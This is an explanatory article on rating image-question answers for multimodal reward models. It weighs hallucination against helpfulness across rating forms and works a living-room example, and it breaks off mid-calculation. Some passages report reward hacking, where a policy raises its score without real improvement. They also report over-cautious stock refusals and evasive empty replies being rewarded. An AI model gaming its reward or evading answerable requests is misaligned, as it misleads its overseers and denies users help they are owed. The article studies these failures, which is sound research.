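# Separating hallucination from helpfulness when people rate image-based answers for reward models

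## What do a rater's judgements teach a model that answers questions about images?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which means making a claim that the image does not support, such as describing a person in an empty room. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human checkers found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of responses from GPT-4V, the most advanced model tested. Models have improved since, but *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still calls hallucinated objects a major challenge.

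Developers correct the fault partly with human judgements. A rater, a person paid to judge or mark model responses, looks at an image, a prompt and two responses, and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices as a training signal.

When a rater calls one response "better", the word covers two qualities. Faithfulness is the degree to which the image supports a response's claims. Helpfulness is how well the response does what the user asked, including how complete and relevant it is. Someone who later trains a model on a single overall choice can't tell how the rater weighed the two, which is the reason for asking about them separately.

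### From a choice to a score

Each recorded choice is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same image and prompt and a label for the better one. Training takes far more judgements than anyone could pay raters to make, so developers usually first train a reward model, which can score any response and replaces the raters from then on.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, extended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from text to images. They fine-tuned a multimodal model on example conversations about images, sampled pairs of responses from it, and collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. Their reward model was a copy of the multimodal model, changed to output a single number at the end of a response instead of the next word.

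To train that number on choices, one needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first response. The function that does this is the logistic function, σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). The loss for one preference pair is then

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

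where r is the score. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a rater would choose as this rater did. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. Other gaps work out like this:

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
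| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

Each training step raises the reward model's score for the answer the rater chose and lowers its score for the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

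The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. The score is not a count of errors or a percentage of true claims.

### From a score to a trained policy

The policy is the model that developers train to produce responses that score well. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data. Far from that data, a policy can raise its score without improving in the way the raters wanted, which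 is called reward hacking. Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without further training, by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the best policy under the penalised objective just described implies a reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, that reward is β · log(p / p_ref), where p is the probability of the response under the policy, p_ref is its probability under a frozen reference model (usually the starting model), and β is the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when this reward is put into the pairwise loss, which can then train the policy directly on preference pairs. Each update makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with more weight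 on pairs the policy still orders wrongly. DPO uses the same labels as before, so it inherits whatever those labels mix together.

Li and colleagues describe the scalar scorer as the standard design for multimodal models by 2026. *MSRL* (2026) calls the alternative the generative type, in which the reward model gives its verdict as text. Not all rewards come from human choices. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a combination of fixed rules for tasks with a checkable answer and another model's grades for open-ended ones.

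### A photograph and three responses

A photograph shows a living room where a small black dog sits on a wooden floor beside a chewed slipper. Behind the dog, a television on the wall shows another dog. A red armchair with a folded blanket on it stands on the left. Nobody else is in the room, and there is no other furniture. The user asks for a detailed description and receives three responses.

**X:** "A small black dog is sitting on a wooden floor, watching a television on the wall that shows another dog. On the left there is a red armchair with a cushion on it."

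**Y:** "A small black dog sits on a wooden floor, intently watching another dog on a wall-mounted television. A slipper it has chewed lies beside it. On the left, a folded blanket rests on a red armchair. Two people are watching from a sofa behind the dog, and there are two remote controls and a bowl of water on the floor. Dogs see only in black and white, so the picture must look grey to it."

**Z:** "The photo appears to show an animal indoors. I can't be sure of anything more."

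The case is invented, but it is close to a real one. Yu and colleagues print model responses alongside a photograph of a black dog watching television. One response lists two people, two remotes and a bowl in the room.

X is fairly detailed and almost entirely correct. Y is the richest of the three and has several errors. Z has no errors and hardly any content. Between them they show four different faults, any of which can cost a response the label "better":

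| Fault | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about the image | a cushion (it is a blanket) | two people, a sofa, remote controls, a bowl | none |
| False claim about the world | none | dogs see only in black and white | none |
| Omission | the slipper | nothing important | nearly everything |
| Unhelpful or evasive reply | no | no | yes |

When Yu and colleagues had raters correct model responses, 41.2% of the hallucinations concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers. Most of the rest concerned attributes and actions. A rater can in principle check all of these against the image.

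The claim about dogs' eyesight is wrong whatever the photograph contains, because dogs see some colours. A rater needs outside knowledge to catch this kind of error, and protocols differ on whether to count it. Sun and colleagues told their raters that a hallucination is an inaccuracy that either the image or real-world knowledge fails to support, so their labels cover both kinds. In practice the two overlap. In one of their examples, the question is where a photo was taken, and the reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". Their trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Houston has two main airports, so naming one requires either more evidence in the picture or a guess from background knowledge. Sun and colleagues present the response as an example of greater helpfulness.

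Omissions are easy to overlook because there is no wrong word to point at. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a set of labelled response pairs for testing reward models, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) explicitly told raters to look for them. In their example, a request for a long caption gets the reply "this is a photo of a person", which raters were to treat as inadequate even though nothing in it is strictly false. A measure that counts only false claims would give that reply a perfect score. Long and colleagues found that models trained with rewards for whole responses often cut hallucinations by making fewer valid claims. Their rewards came from lists of the objects in each image instead of from raters, but any reward that ignores omissions would allow the same shortcut.

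The last fault, evasion, is failing to answer a request when the image would allow an answer. Z is evasive because the dog is in plain view. Caution is not always a fault, though. Sun and colleagues show a question about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, paired with an image of a parked motorcycle with no rider. Two earlier models answered "a woman" and "a man". Their trained model replied that the image did not provide enough information, which is closer to the truth, although the best reply is that nobody is riding the motorcycle. A rater therefore has to check the image before judging whether "I can't tell" is evasive.

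### Why raters split over X and Y

Most people would put Z last. Choosing between X and Y is harder. A rater who thinks of a blind user relying on the description would consider two nonexistent people a serious error and easily prefer X. A rater who thinks of the dog's owner, asking out of curiosity, would prefer Y because it includes the slipper and gets the blanket right, and the imaginary water bowl does the owner no harm. Both raters read the photograph correctly but disagree about what the description is for, which the question "which is better?" leaves them to decide.

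Yu and colleagues report that this is normal for long responses. Raters usually could not agree on an overall ranking when each response had its own strengths and flaws. Text-only studies report similar results. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers and raters agreed on which of two chat responses was better only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's text-only chat models, reports that raters agree more when the two responses clearly differ in quality, which X and Y do not.

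Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose X over Y. The reward model that best fits those labels scores X higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. The raters may have split because they value different things, but the gap would be the same if they all found the responses nearly equal and picked more or less at random, or if some of the 40 who chose Y had not noticed that the sofa was missing.

The labels for X don't show the rater's reason either. A rater may choose X because Y invents people, is wrong about dogs, or is too long. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, note that pairwise labels in general identify the preferred response but not the evidence for preferring it or how to improve the other one. The reward model has to infer the reason from whatever tends to separate chosen from rejected responses across the dataset, so it can learn to reward brevity if that fits the labels.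 Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, add that the reward model's score also hides the reason, since one number cannot show whether a model misread the image or reasoned badly about it.

Li and colleagues trained a small scorer to rank captions written by people above captions that a model had written for the same images. The two sets differed in authorship, length and style as well as accuracy, and the scorer learned the wrong differences. It got 36% of pairs right on Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing, and in best-of-n sampling it selected the more hallucinated captions. No rater had compared the training captions, so the test does not measure the quality of human labels, but it shows that a reward model can learn almost the opposite of what its developers intended from pairs that look sensible.

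Bai and colleagues documented a text-only case much like Y against Z. A user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests Google. The other is long and confident, and it gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250 (the real figures are 538 and 270). The researchers rated the honest reply higher, but their reward models strongly favoured the inaccurate one. Both replies were written by people, which made them unlike the training data, and this was the worst example the researchers found. Even so, the raters whose judgements trained those models were told that "lying isn't helpful" but were not expected to check facts in any depth, and they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

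### The precedent from text

By then, researchers working on text-only models had already replaced one label with two, though for a different pair of qualities. Bai and colleagues collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Llama 2 team did the same for helpfulness and safety, because instructions for making a bomb can be helpful but unsafe, and because separate tasks let them give raters specific guidelines for each. They also trained a reward model for each quality. Each model did best on its own kind of test pair, but the helpfulness model led by seven percentage points on helpfulness pairs, while the safety model led by less than two on safety pairs.

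The two qualities are still in tension after the label is split. Bai and colleagues found that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on harmlessness, and some of their early policies gave stock, over-cautious responses to anything remotely sensitive. Z is the same kind of reply, and a reward for faithfulness alone would favour it.

Sun and colleagues cite both projects as the inspiration for separating responses that are merely less helpful from responses that contradict the image. They had raters compare responses on hallucination first and use helpfulness only to break a tie, though they still trained a single reward model on the result. The analogy with safety is loose, because whether a reply is harmful depends a good deal on the developer's guidelines, which have no bearing on whether an image shows two people on a sofa behind the dog.

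## What are raters asked about a whole response?

For LLaVA-RLHF, which they trained in 2023, Sun and colleagues split the judgement into two questions. Raters first answer "Which response has fewer hallucinations in terms of the given image?" Only those who call it a tie go on to the second question, where they choose the response that is "more helpful or less incorrect".

The instructions above the questions call the two qualities honesty and helpfulness. An honest response gives accurate information and expresses uncertainty without misleading the user. A helpful response makes a good attempt at the user's task, in an engaging way and without doing harm. If only one response hallucinates, or if both do and one is worse, the rater should choose the more honest one. If neither hallucinates, the rater should choose the more helpful one.

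The instructions and the questions don't quite match. Sun and colleagues define hallucination to include errors about the world, but Question 1 is only about the image, so a rater could reasonably count or ignore a claim like the one about dogs' eyesight in response Y. Under the instructions, raters compare helpfulness only when neither response contains hallucinations, but Question 2 follows any tie, even one where both responses have five errors. Question 2 also covers accuracy as well as helpfulness, because it includes the phrase "less incorrect."

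Sun and colleagues also gave raters worked examples. In one, two responses describe a busy street. One wrongly mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the other wrongly mentions a man with an umbrella. According to the answer provided with the example, the umbrella response has fewer hallucinations, so a difference of one error should decide the choice. In another example, two responses give advice to a beginner skier. Both are faithful to the image, and the one that better addresses the risks of the slope shown is preferred as more helpful.

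Another example contradicts itself. The user asks how a cat benefits from its sleeping place, and one response wrongly describes the cat's paws as tucked under its chest. In the printed answer, that response is the one with fewer hallucinations, but in the explanation beneath, it is the one with more. A diagram elsewhere in the paper labels the responses correctly, so the printed answer is probably a mistake. According to the explanation, the faithful response is also more helpful, but this is "not important in this example". The form had no place for raters to record which response was more helpful.

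The response pairs came from 10,000 conversations about images that Sun and colleagues had kept back from the first stage of training. Their model regenerated the last reply of each conversation, with enough randomness in the sampling to produce different answers. They recruited 28 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and screened them with a five-question test. They first reported spending $3,000, or 30 cents a comparison, but the version published in 2024 gives $5,000, including trials. On a held-out set, the raters agreed 69% of the time. Half the raters judged about 278 items or fewer, while one judged 4,006, so that rater's idea of a tie had a large influence on the dataset.

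### The form applied to the living room

Of the three descriptions of the dog in the living room, X has one wrong cushion, Y has invented people and furniture, and Z has almost no content.

When comparing X and Y, a careful rater answers Question 1 with X and stops. The same rater picks Z over Y, and also picks Z over X because Z has no errors and X has one. The resulting ranking is Z first, X second and Y last, although most people would put Z last. A rater who overlooks the cushion sees X and Z as tied on hallucination, so they go on to Question 2 and pick X. That label is more sensible, even though it results from a mistake in checking the image.

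Question 1 is about hallucinations, and Z has none. One could still object to Z under the instructions on honesty, since claiming to be unsure about a dog in plain view is misleading.

How much this matters depends on how often such pairs occur. Sun and colleagues drew both responses in a pair from the same model, which normally tried to answer, so a pair as lopsided as X and Z was probably rare in their data. But the reward model must still score whatever the policy later produces, including replies like Z. If raters always preferred the empty reply in the few relevant pairs, the reward model won't learn from those pairs to give such replies low scores.

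Some forms don't ask about helpfulness. For *LPOI* (2025), a paper on a preference-training method, raters compared two descriptions of an image and chose the one that was "more reliable and accurate". A single question is reasonable for that paper's purpose, which was to compare finished models on hallucination. As training data, these labels would favour Z even more consistently than labels from Sun and colleagues' form, because they include no tie-break on helpfulness.

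### What the tie-break leaves out

Sun and colleagues define each training record as an image, a prompt, two responses and a number identifying the preferred one. The record does not show whether Question 1 or Question 2 decided the preference. The reward model gets the same kind of label whether a response was preferred because it invents less or because it is more useful to the skier, and has to fit both kinds of preference with one score.

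A developer could store the answers to the two questions separately. Sun and colleagues wrote that they were considering a separate reward model for honesty, and the answers to Question 1 would be enough to train one. But raters judge helpfulness only when the responses tie on hallucination, so a helpfulness model trained on this data would be limited to those pairs.

Learning helpfulness from pairs that tie on faithfulness gives cleaner labels than ordinary overall choices, because the rater's preference can't be a reaction to one response having more errors. But tied pairs are not a representative sample of all pairs. Two responses tie most easily when they make few claims about the image, or when the rater can't find the errors. The skiing question is an example of the first case, because most of the advice would hold for any slope. A helpfulness model that learned mainly from such pairs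 would then have to score long, detailed descriptions, where the choice between X and Y arises.

A developer also can't learn from ties how much helpfulness an error is worth. The record for X and Y would be "X preferred" whether Y included every detail the user wanted or was useless. Nor can the developer learn from these labels how often the more faithful response is less helpful, which is the first thing they would want to know before deciding how to weigh faithfulness against helpfulness.

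### How the rule can produce a cycle

Putting hallucination first has another consequence, which Sun and colleagues do not report. It is an inference from the rule on their form.

Suppose three descriptions of the same image differ in length. Call them Short, Medium and Long. Short contains one error, Medium two and Long three. Each extra stretch of description adds useful detail, so Long is the most helpful and Short the least. Suppose also that raters notice a difference of two errors but miss a difference of one. They would then judge the pairs as follows:

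| Pair | Question 1 | Question 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and Medium | tie | Medium is more helpful | Medium |
| Medium and Long | tie | Long is more helpful | Long |
| Short and Long | Short has fewer | not reached | Short |

Each description wins once and loses once. No single score r can reproduce these choices, because they require r(Medium) > r(Short), r(Long) > r(Medium) and r(Short) > r(Long), which together make r(Short) greater than itself.

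A reward model trained on the three pairs still has to settle on some scores. The pairwise loss from the previous section depends on the three gaps between winner and loser:

r(Medium) − r(Short), r(Long) − r(Medium), r(Short) − r(Long)

Every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the gaps always add up to zero. Any attempt to fit one choice well makes another fit worse:

| Scores for Short, Medium, Long | Losses for the three pairs | Total |
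|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69 | 2.08 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.31 + 0.31 + 2.13 | 2.75 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.31 + 1.31 + 0.13 | 2.75 |

Equal scores give the lowest possible total loss. The loss −log σ(gap) is strictly convex, which means its graph curves upwards everywhere. For such a function, the average of its values at three points is at least its value at the average of the points. The three gaps average zero, where the loss is log 2, so the total is at least 3 log 2, or about 2.08. It equals 3 log 2 only when all three gaps are zero, so the reward model ends up giving the same score to a response with one error as to a response with three.

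That result assumes that the three kinds of pair are equally common, which may well be false. When one model writes both responses, the two will often have similar numbers of errors, which makes neighbouring pairs more common than the pair of Short and Long. If the dataset contains two of each neighbouring pair for every pair of Short and Long, the loss is lowest when Medium scores 0.53 above Short and Long scores 0.53 above Medium. Long then gets the highest score despite having the most errors. The reward model would predict a 74% chance that a rater prefers Long to Short, although raters in this example always choose Short. If pairs of Short and Long were more common than neighbouring pairs, Short would get the highest score.

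The cycle can occur even though real raters don't have a sharp threshold. Let p₁ be the chance that a rater notices a difference of one error, and p₂ the chance of noticing a difference of two. If raters treat a missed difference as a tie on errors, Medium beats Short and Long beats Medium, each with probability 1 − p₁, while Short beats Long with probability p₂. Majorities form a cycle whenever p₁ is below 50% and p₂ is above it, for example at 40% and 60%.

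Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It compares options by the more important quality if they differ enough on it, and otherwise by the less important one. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience. Because IQ scores are unreliable, the employer treats candidates within three points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced. If three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and those with higher IQs have less experience, the employer prefers 120 to 122 and 122 to 124 for their experience, but 124 to 120 for intelligence.

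Tversky remarks that the rule is "particularly appealing whenever the relevant dimension is noisy". The number of errors raters count in a long description is noisy. He also notes that options can be placed on a single scale of preference, as a scalar reward model does, only if preferences are transitive, meaning they contain no such cycles.

To test whether people choose like this, Tversky offered Harvard undergraduates pairs of gambles that ran in small steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. From 18 students, he selected eight whose first choices suggested the pattern and tested them over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight made cyclic choices. They tended to choose the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles and the better odds between distant ones. The participants said afterwards that they were almost certain their preferences had been transitive.

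*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) revisits Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that there is no unambiguous proof that individuals have intransitive preferences. That dispute is about the rules people choose for themselves. Raters for LLaVA-RLHF were given the rule in their instructions, so the open question for them is how often they overlooked a single error. A rater who counted perfectly, as the umbrella example requires, would never produce a cycle. The 69% agreement suggests that many judgements fell short of perfect counting, but it doesn't show which ones.

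Some reward models compare responses without scoring them on a single scale. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance, describes one that reads two responses together and outputs which is better. Its developers found this more robust than Bradley–Terry scoring. They don't connect the advantage with cycles, but such a model could represent one because it never has to put all three descriptions in a single order. The policy would still get contradictory feedback about which description to write.

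### Grading each response before comparing

The cycle arises because raters apply the threshold to the difference between two responses. Medium counts as equal to Short in one comparison and to Long in another, but Short and Long do not count as equal. If raters first grade each response by itself and keep that grade in every comparison, the hallucination step can no longer produce a cycle.

Yasunaga and colleagues used a form like this to build Multimodal RewardBench. Raters first considered each response separately, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether it contained major errors, omissions or inaccuracies, and briefly explaining any problem. They then compared the two responses overall, considering helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, on a five-point scale that ran from the first being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". Three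 raters answered every item, and the majority answer was used.

Yasunaga and colleagues combined the raters' answers afterwards. If only one response passed the yes-or-no question about major errors, they stored the pair as correct against incorrect. If both passed or both failed, they used the overall comparison and stored the pair as a preference. Correctness comes first here too, but the rater makes every judgement each time. They used this form for the benchmark's general image tasks, such as long captions, and kept 623 pairs of correct against incorrect responses and 654 preference pairs. The question about major errors therefore did not separate the responses in about half of these pairs.

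Sun and colleagues also used a different grading scheme to test models on MMHal-Bench, their set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-4 graded each response from 0 to 6. Responses with a hallucination got 0 to 2 and those without one got 3 to 6, with higher grades in each range for more informative responses. Unlike their form for raters, this scale records informativeness even when a response contains a hallucination.

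Neither scheme can produce circular preferences at the hallucination step, yet they rank the three living-room responses in opposite orders. Under Yasunaga and colleagues' form, X passes if the rater considers a cushion and a missing slipper minor. Y fails for its inventions and Z for its omissions, and most raters would then prefer Y to Z overall. On the scale from 0 to 6, Z gets a 3 because it is uninformative but contains no hallucination. Y gets a 2, and X, which hallucinates and is less informative than Y, gets a 1.

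| Form | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Questions 1 and 2 | Z | X | Y |
| Sun and colleagues, grades 0 to 6 | Z | Y | X |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | X | Y | Z |

All three put hallucination or correctness first. The results differ because of smaller decisions about whether a minor error counts and whether an omission is an error. If any error counts, X's mistake about the cushion puts it in the same class as Y. If omissions count as errors, Z can't win by leaving things out, but a response can then fail without saying anything untrue. Yes-or-no answers alone would not distinguish false statements from omissions, but the brief explanations that Yasunaga and colleagues asked for would help.

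### Three scales, written reasons and a ranking

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a project led by researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses a much fuller form. More than 50 raters worked for two months on about 30,000 prompts, most of them about images and the rest about video or safety. Eight researchers checked the work and sent weak labels back. This produced 120,000 comparison pairs, twelve times as many as in LLaVA-RLHF. The responses came from several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they would differ more in style than two samples from one model.

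For every response, the rater gives three scores from 1 to 5, for faithfulness, helpfulness and ethics, and writes down the reason. The rater then ranks all the responses to the prompt, notes any ties and explains the ranking. Long questions took more than eight minutes each on average. The labels for faithfulness and helpfulness, from lowest to highest, are:

| Faithfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
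| Severely inaccurate | Not helpful |
| Partially inaccurate | Partially helpful |
| Moderately accurate | Moderately helpful |
| Accurate | Helpful |
| Highly accurate | Very helpful |

Faithfulness covers the objects in the image, their relationships and their attributes. Helpfulness covers relevance, following the user's instructions and adding to the user's understanding. The ethics scale covers safety, privacy, fairness and harm, and would matter for a medical scan or a photograph of an identifiable person. All three responses about the dog would get the same ethics score.

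The scales are harder to use than they look. A response is "severely inaccurate" if it has major errors or refers to objects that don't exist. Read literally, that gives X a 1 for mentioning a cushion, the same score as Y, which mentions two people and a sofa. A more lenient rater would treat the cushion as a badly described blanket and consider a higher grade. The next grade is for responses that are mostly correct but inaccurate in some details, and the one above it is for responses that are generally accurate with minor errors. X seems to fit either, so it could score 1, 2 or 3 depending on the rater. Z makes only correct claims and fits "accurate", a 4.

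The top faithfulness grade also rewards completeness, which belongs to helpfulness. A "highly accurate" response has to be exceptionally precise and "include useful additional details". Suppose someone corrects X so that it mentions a blanket instead of a cushion. It now has no errors and earns a 4. If it also mentioned the chewed slipper, it might earn a 5. Neither version contains a false claim, so the extra point is for completeness. A reward model trained only on the faithfulness scores would still learn, at the top of the scale, to prefer the more detailed of two faultless responses.

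The top grade does prevent an empty response from getting full marks for faithfulness, which a developer worried about evasive models might want. But the protection is weak, because Z is still only one grade short of perfect and ahead of X on any of the readings above.

Accuracy can also affect helpfulness scores. The helpfulness grades refer to relevant information and valuable insights, but not to false claims. One rater could give Y a high score for covering the slipper, the blanket and everything else of interest, while a rater who thinks that information about imaginary people has no value would give it a low one. Both scores would follow the guidelines. Using separate scales doesn't guarantee that raters will judge accuracy and helpfulness separately if the definitions overlap.

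Even so, the scores preserve much of the information that Sun and colleagues' form discards. The scores for X and Z would show that Z is more faithful and X more helpful, so a developer could see the conflict and decide what to do about it. The developer could later rank the responses by faithfulness first, using helpfulness to break ties, as in LLaVA-RLHF. That ranking would have no cycles, because each response keeps its own score. But a developer couldn't recover helpfulness scores from a dataset in which raters didn't judge helpfulness.

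The overall ranking is closer to an ordinary preference label. Zhang and colleagues told raters to consider all the criteria but set no weights, so each rater decides how much an invented sofa matters. The ranking can't contain a cycle within one set of responses, because the rater has to put them all in order at once. Raters whose preferences among Short, Medium and Long form a cycle still have to choose an order, and the written reason may show which preference they set aside.

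The reasons can be useful in simpler cases too. In one example from the paper, the user asks whether California has a higher value than Alaska on a map of poverty rates. Two responses correctly answer yes, but one correctly reads California's shading as 8.7% to 10.3%, while the other misreads it as 10.4% to 14.4%. The rater noted that the weaker response's answer is correct but its description is not. A preference alone would not show that the weaker response's answer was right. Zhang and colleagues later had GPT-4o expand such notes into longer critiques for training their reward model.

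### Writing a response to break a tie

When Sun and colleagues' raters found no difference in hallucination, they compared the responses on helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues had raters break ties by writing a new response. If several responses were equally bad, the rater wrote a correct answer, which served as the winner. If several were equally good, the rater wrote a flawed version, which served as the loser. The flawed version was a wrong option for a multiple-choice question, or a text with false information inserted for a long response. The paper's main text describes both procedures, but the guidelines in its appendix cover only the flawed version, so it is unclear how consistently raters wrote correct answers.

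On a hard question, every model may fail, and comparing two wrong answers shows at best which is less wrong. If a person writes a correct answer, the reward model can be trained to prefer it to the wrong ones. But the human answer also differs from the models' answers in style, so the reward model might learn to recognise human prose instead of correctness.

A flawed copy partly avoids that problem. If "cushion" replaces "blanket" in an otherwise correct description, the two versions have the same length, tone and detail. The reward model can then learn only from the error, which makes the comparison a very clean label for faithfulness.

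The weakness of having people insert errors is that their errors differ from the ones models make. The *Seed1.5-VL* developers avoided inserting errors when they built their own synthetic pairs, for a similar reason. Citing several earlier studies, they warn that reward models tend to learn the patterns that distinguish edited text from the original, and then do poorly on other data. If raters tend to put their errors in the last sentence, or to choose implausible ones, a reward model can learn those patterns without looking at the image. The warning is about synthetic data in general, and the developers did not test it on Zhang and colleagues' pairs, whose errors people wrote by hand. Zhang and colleagues also mixed these pairs with comparisons of unedited responses, which should reduce the problem.

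### Other forms from 2025 and 2026

On ByteDance's own form, human raters compare several responses on a five-point scale. They also highlight problems, such as hallucination or a lack of helpfulness, and explain each in detail. They then pick the response that would need the least editing, which is a practical way to weigh hallucination against helpfulness. For example, if X needs one word changed, Y needs two sentences removed and a phrase cut, and Z needs a complete rewrite, they would pick X.

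Before the raters start, the latest reward model proposes a ranking. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, this saves time and makes the judgements more consistent and objective. But it could make them more consistent without making them more objective. If raters lean towards the proposed ranking, they will agree more with each other and also with the old reward model's mistakes, which the new model then learns. The developers also sensibly revised their guidelines as their standards changed, so a label's meaning may depend on when a rater gave it, unless someone reviews the older labels.

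Many recent projects still collect a single preference. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations that include visual evidence, gave raters four criteria, including whether a response fits the dialogue and the visual evidence and whether it offers practical support. Raters used all four to make one choice and did not score them separately. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) had raters rank eight responses to each image from best to worst. Each ranking yields 28 pairs with no cycles among them, which uses a rater's time efficiently but does not record faithfulness separately.

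*Omni-Reward* (2025) instead had its raters, who were the paper's own authors, write the criteria for each pair. For each criterion, they then marked one response as better or the two as equal, so the labels show when a response wins on one criterion and loses on another. But a pair has a faithfulness label only if the rater thought to write that criterion, so a pair without one may still contain hallucinations.

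Another option is to separate the tasks completely. For *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), raters in one task marked the parts of a conversation that conflicted with the image. In another, they ranked conversations by realism and were told to ignore whether the model's answers were correct. That instruction is a useful example for rating helpfulness, though helpfulness is a different quality from realism. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues told raters to judge helpfulness as if every claim were true.

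Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination should come first. Zou and colleagues instruct models that act as judges to use the image as evidence but not to "reduce the task to literal visual fact-checking". A natural inference can count in a response's favour if the prompt invites it and nothing in the image contradicts it. For instance, X and Y both say the dog is watching the television. A photograph can show which way a dog is facing but hardly what it is paying attention to. A strict rater answering Question 1 might therefore count the description as a hallucination, while a judge following Zou and colleagues would probably accept it. Their instructions do not allow invented objects or guesses presented as certain, so the judge would still mark Y down for the people on the sofa.

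The forms compare as follows:

| Form | What it records about faithfulness | What it records about helpfulness | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | which response hallucinates less, or a tie | which is more helpful, after a tie only | helpfulness wherever hallucination differs, and the size of any difference |
| Yasunaga and colleagues | whether each response has major errors or omissions | part of an overall comparison | a separate helpfulness judgement |
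| Zhang and colleagues | a score for each response, with reasons | a score for each response, with reasons | the weights behind the overall ranking, unless the rater explains them |
| *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* | highlighted problems, with explanations | highlighted problems, with explanations | a separate score for each quality |
| *Omni-Reward* | a comparison, if the rater chooses that criterion | a comparison, if the rater chooses that criterion | any quality the rater did not think to list |
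| *FACES* and *You Only Judge Once* | nothing separate | nothing separate | the reasons for the overall choice |

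## What changes when raters mark or correct the wrong words?

Raters attach a span label to particular words instead of to the whole response, so it shows which words were at fault, unlike a preference for one response over another. Two projects applied span labels to image descriptions in 2023. Raters marked the incorrect words in one project and replaced them in the other.

### Marking every part of a description

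Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, describe M-HalDetect, a dataset they first released in 2023. They took 4,000 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, and had a multimodal model called InstructBLIP describe each one four times. Ten raters then worked through the 16,000 descriptions and labelled them in segments, often shorter than a sentence:

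| Label | When a rater uses it |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The objects exist, and their descriptions and relationships fit the image |
| Inaccurate | An object doesn't exist, a description is wrong, or an interpretation is implausible |
| Analysis | The segment interprets the scene in a subjective way that the image can't settle |
| Unsure | The rater can't decide on any of the other labels |

Before starting, each rater had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. Raters could skip a few words when a sentence had many segments, and any word they left unmarked counted as Accurate. This saves time, but a hallucination the rater overlooked, such as the cushion in X, can't be told apart in the data from a claim the rater checked.

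In Y, the sentence about the people, the remote controls and the bowl would be Inaccurate. The claim about dogs' eyesight would also be Inaccurate, because it is an implausible interpretation. "Intently" might count as Analysis.

### How segment labels become a score

Gunjal and colleagues made a reward model from InstructBLIP by replacing its last layer with a classifier. The classifier takes the image and the text up to the end of a segment, then predicts the segment's label. With two classes, Accurate and Inaccurate, it labeled 84% of segments correctly. However, this version relies on segment boundaries marked by raters, so it can't score a new response, which has none.

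They therefore also trained classifiers on whole sentences, which ordinary software can find. They labeled a sentence Inaccurate if any segment in it was Inaccurate or Unsure, so a blurred shape that may or may not be a cat got the same label as an invented cat. This is a cautious choice for a detector, but a policy trained on it could learn to avoid claims that are hard to check, including true ones. The two-class sentence model classified 79% of sentences correctly.

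To score a full response, Gunjal and colleagues took the predicted probability that each sentence is free of hallucination, computed its negative logarithm, and averaged over the sentences. Zero is a perfect score, and higher is worse. Suppose the reward model assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct sentence and 0.1 to every sentence with an error. The three descriptions of the living room then come out like this, counting all of Y's last two sentences as wrong:

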